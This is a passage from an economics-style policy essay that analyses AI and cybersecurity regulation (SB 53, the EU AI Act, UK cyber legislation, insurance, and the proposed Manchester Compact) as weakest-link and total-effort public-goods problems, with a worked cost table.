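California's main law on advanced AI, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to CalMatters. All developers of the most advanced models must publish basic information about those models, even if their annual revenue is below $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). New York and Illinois now have laws on the same subjects (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)).

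SB 53 resembles a negligence rule in which each developer chooses its own standard of care. A large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. But a developer that promises weak safeguards and keeps its promise has complied. In the earlier four-model example, help with breaking into a neglected network would still cost $2,000. The penalty may also encourage developers to promise less.

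The penalty is also far too small to serve as Varian's fine, which has to equal the harm to others. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. It saves society $10 million on average. If the developer expected to pay a $1 million penalty after such a loss, the safeguard would save it only $10,000 in penalties on average. Lawsuits might add to that saving.

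SB 53 is better suited to collecting evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. Producing this evidence is close to a best-shot problem, since what California learns can help every other government decide where to set a minimum. The law has gaps even for this purpose. According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also didn't cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Leaving out near misses is a mistake, because regulators can learn from them before harm occurs.

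Revenue is also a poor basis for deciding which developers face stricter duties. A small company with a highly capable model would face the lighter duties, even though it could have the weakest safeguards an attacker can find. A capability threshold would fit the weakest-link argument better. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the state has since passed measures on independent audits. Audits could show whether a developer met a common standard if California adopted one.

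The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a common minimum, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It also requires developers to disclose information to regulators, whereas California requires them to publish it. In a weakest-link problem, confidential disclosure lets a regulator find the least careful developer without revealing it to attackers. Public disclosure lets careful developers see whether their rivals are careful too, which matters if they have promised to match one another's precautions.

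A regional law has limited reach, however. AI companies have sometimes delayed new models in the EU and the UK or kept them out, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026). Keeping a model out of Europe doesn't protect Europeans from an attacker who uses it elsewhere, and it may deprive European defenders of a useful tool.

### Warnings, insurance and public money

Attackers can try a technique on many targets and learn what works, while each defender usually sees only the attacks on its own systems. To correct this, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, propose a national system modeled on how American doctors and laboratories report diseases to a central agency. The federal government would set common definitions, collect reports, fund research and coordinate the response to major attacks. They write that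 nobody can currently say accurately how many data breaches happened last year.

Designing the reporting system is a best-shot task because one good set of definitions is enough, while filling it with reports is a total-effort task. In an earlier example, a company lost 2 by sharing a warning that benefited the group as a whole. Either a payment slightly above 2 or a legal duty to report would solve this.

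Dykstra and Yurcik are less convincing when they argue that security spending in general benefits others. In their view, a bank with strong defenses forces attackers to develop new methods, which makes attacking anyone harder. But an attacker who compares targets may choose a different bank instead. Subsidizing shared warnings is the safer policy, because they help other potential targets without diverting the attacker to them.

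Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require organizations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This fits the total-effort structure only if the authorities pass useful warnings on quickly. The bill also tightens the rules for essential services and extends them to data centers and managed IT providers. That suits a weakest-link problem well, because one failure at a shared supplier can affect many customers. The bill leaves out government services, and the government has promised only to review whether to include them, even though the Department for Work and Pensions has just suffered an attack that the prime minister suspects involved AI.

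Cyber insurers can set standards too, by refusing to cover a company that lacks backups or a second login check. How much security an insurer wants depends on whose losses it covers. An insurer that covered all twenty defenders in the laggard example would want each to supply 2.26 units, because that level minimizes the combined cost of losses and security. An insurer that covered only the laggard's own loss of 2 would require 0.69, which the laggard supplies anyway. Insurance requirements therefore suit harm that stays with the victim, such as a shop's losses to a scam. On a shared network they are too low, unless one insurer covers most of the members or the policy also pays for harm to others. They also don't apply to a laggard who has no insurance.

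Funding open-source maintainers makes sense for a best-shot problem whose provider is already known, such as writing a fix. Industry's support for JavaScript maintainers through the OpenJS Foundation is an example. But a product with 50 components depends on the maintainer with the least time, and a fund that rewards the most popular projects may never reach that person.

Britain's latest budget adds £500 million for several of these purposes, including tests of advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Testing and new tools are best-shot investments, so a few capable teams should get that money. Schools and councils are more often laggards, but splitting the money equally among them could achieve little. If £100 million went to 25,000 organizations, each would get £4,000, too little to hire anyone. A central service that patched and monitored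 their systems could do more, much as a good web host protects thousands of customers.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI. The proposal has four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Its main concern is losing control of AI, and only the last part deals directly with misuse.

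The compact treats misuse defense as a weakest-link problem among countries, in which one country with weak rules could endanger the rest. This is right for countries where developers build highly capable models, but much less so for the others. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. If every G20 member except those two signed, an attacker could still use the least protected capable model from either. The other signatures would mainly guard against developers moving to a country with lighter rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight".

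Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling AI safety a global public good can blur the responsibility of the few companies and countries with the most power over it. A compact that imposes the same duties on everyone could have this effect. Poorer countries may also see safety rules as a barrier to development, as many saw limits on emissions. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". For AI, this would mean strict duties for countries with leading developers and practical help for the rest. Britain's offer to share the expertise of its AI Security Institute is a start, and resembles a subsidy in kind to countries that lag behind.

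Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The weakest-link argument only partly supports this order. A British law couldn't raise standards at foreign developers that don't sell in Britain, but a visible first move can encourage others to follow. In laboratory experiments, leaders who moved first got others to follow in some groups but not in most. Where total harm is the sum of many separate harms, as with everyday fraud, Britain has no reason to wait, because each improvement at home helps whether or not other countries act.

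### The price of a wrong diagnosis

The twenty defenders from the laggard example can show what happens when a government picks the wrong remedy. It can pay one strong defender to supply 5.26 units, which is the optimum under total effort, or require 2.26 units from everyone, which is the optimum under weakest link. The table gives the group's total benefit minus all its security costs:

| Policy | If the structure is total effort | If the structure is weakest link |
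|---|---|---|
| None | 170.5 | 82.1 |
| Pay one strong defender to supply 5.26 | 185.7 | 77.6 |
| Require 2.26 from all twenty | 146.8 | 126.8 |

Either mistake leaves the group worse off than no policy. Under total effort, the standard requires twenty defenders to do work that one could do, and the gain in reliability from 0.90 to nearly 1 isn't worth the added effort. Under weakest link, the strong defender's extra effort is wasted because reliability stays at 0.50.

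Both mistakes are easy to make with AI. A government could require the developer of a weak model to guard against sophisticated hacking that the model can't do, which would use up money and inspectors' time without making an attack any harder. Or it could pay for better DNA screening software while a supplier that attackers know about doesn't screen at all. Blomquist and colleagues warn of a similar risk in choosing between national and international action, which is wasting time on a treaty when individual organizations can solve the problem themselves, or on individual firms when they can't.

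A government that must choose between the two policies without knowing the structure should compare the losses. With these numbers, the common standard is better if the chance of a weakest-link problem is above about 44 percent.

A cybersecurity agency could also run a trial. Dykstra and Yurcik point out that security measures are easier to test than many medical treatments because people can wipe and restart a compromised computer. The agency could recruit several hundred similar networks, pay to improve the least protected member in a random half of them, and spend the same amount on the best protected member in the rest. If breaches declined only in the first half, the money would be better spent on the least protected members. If they declined equally in both, the agency could fund whichever defenders do the work most cheaply.
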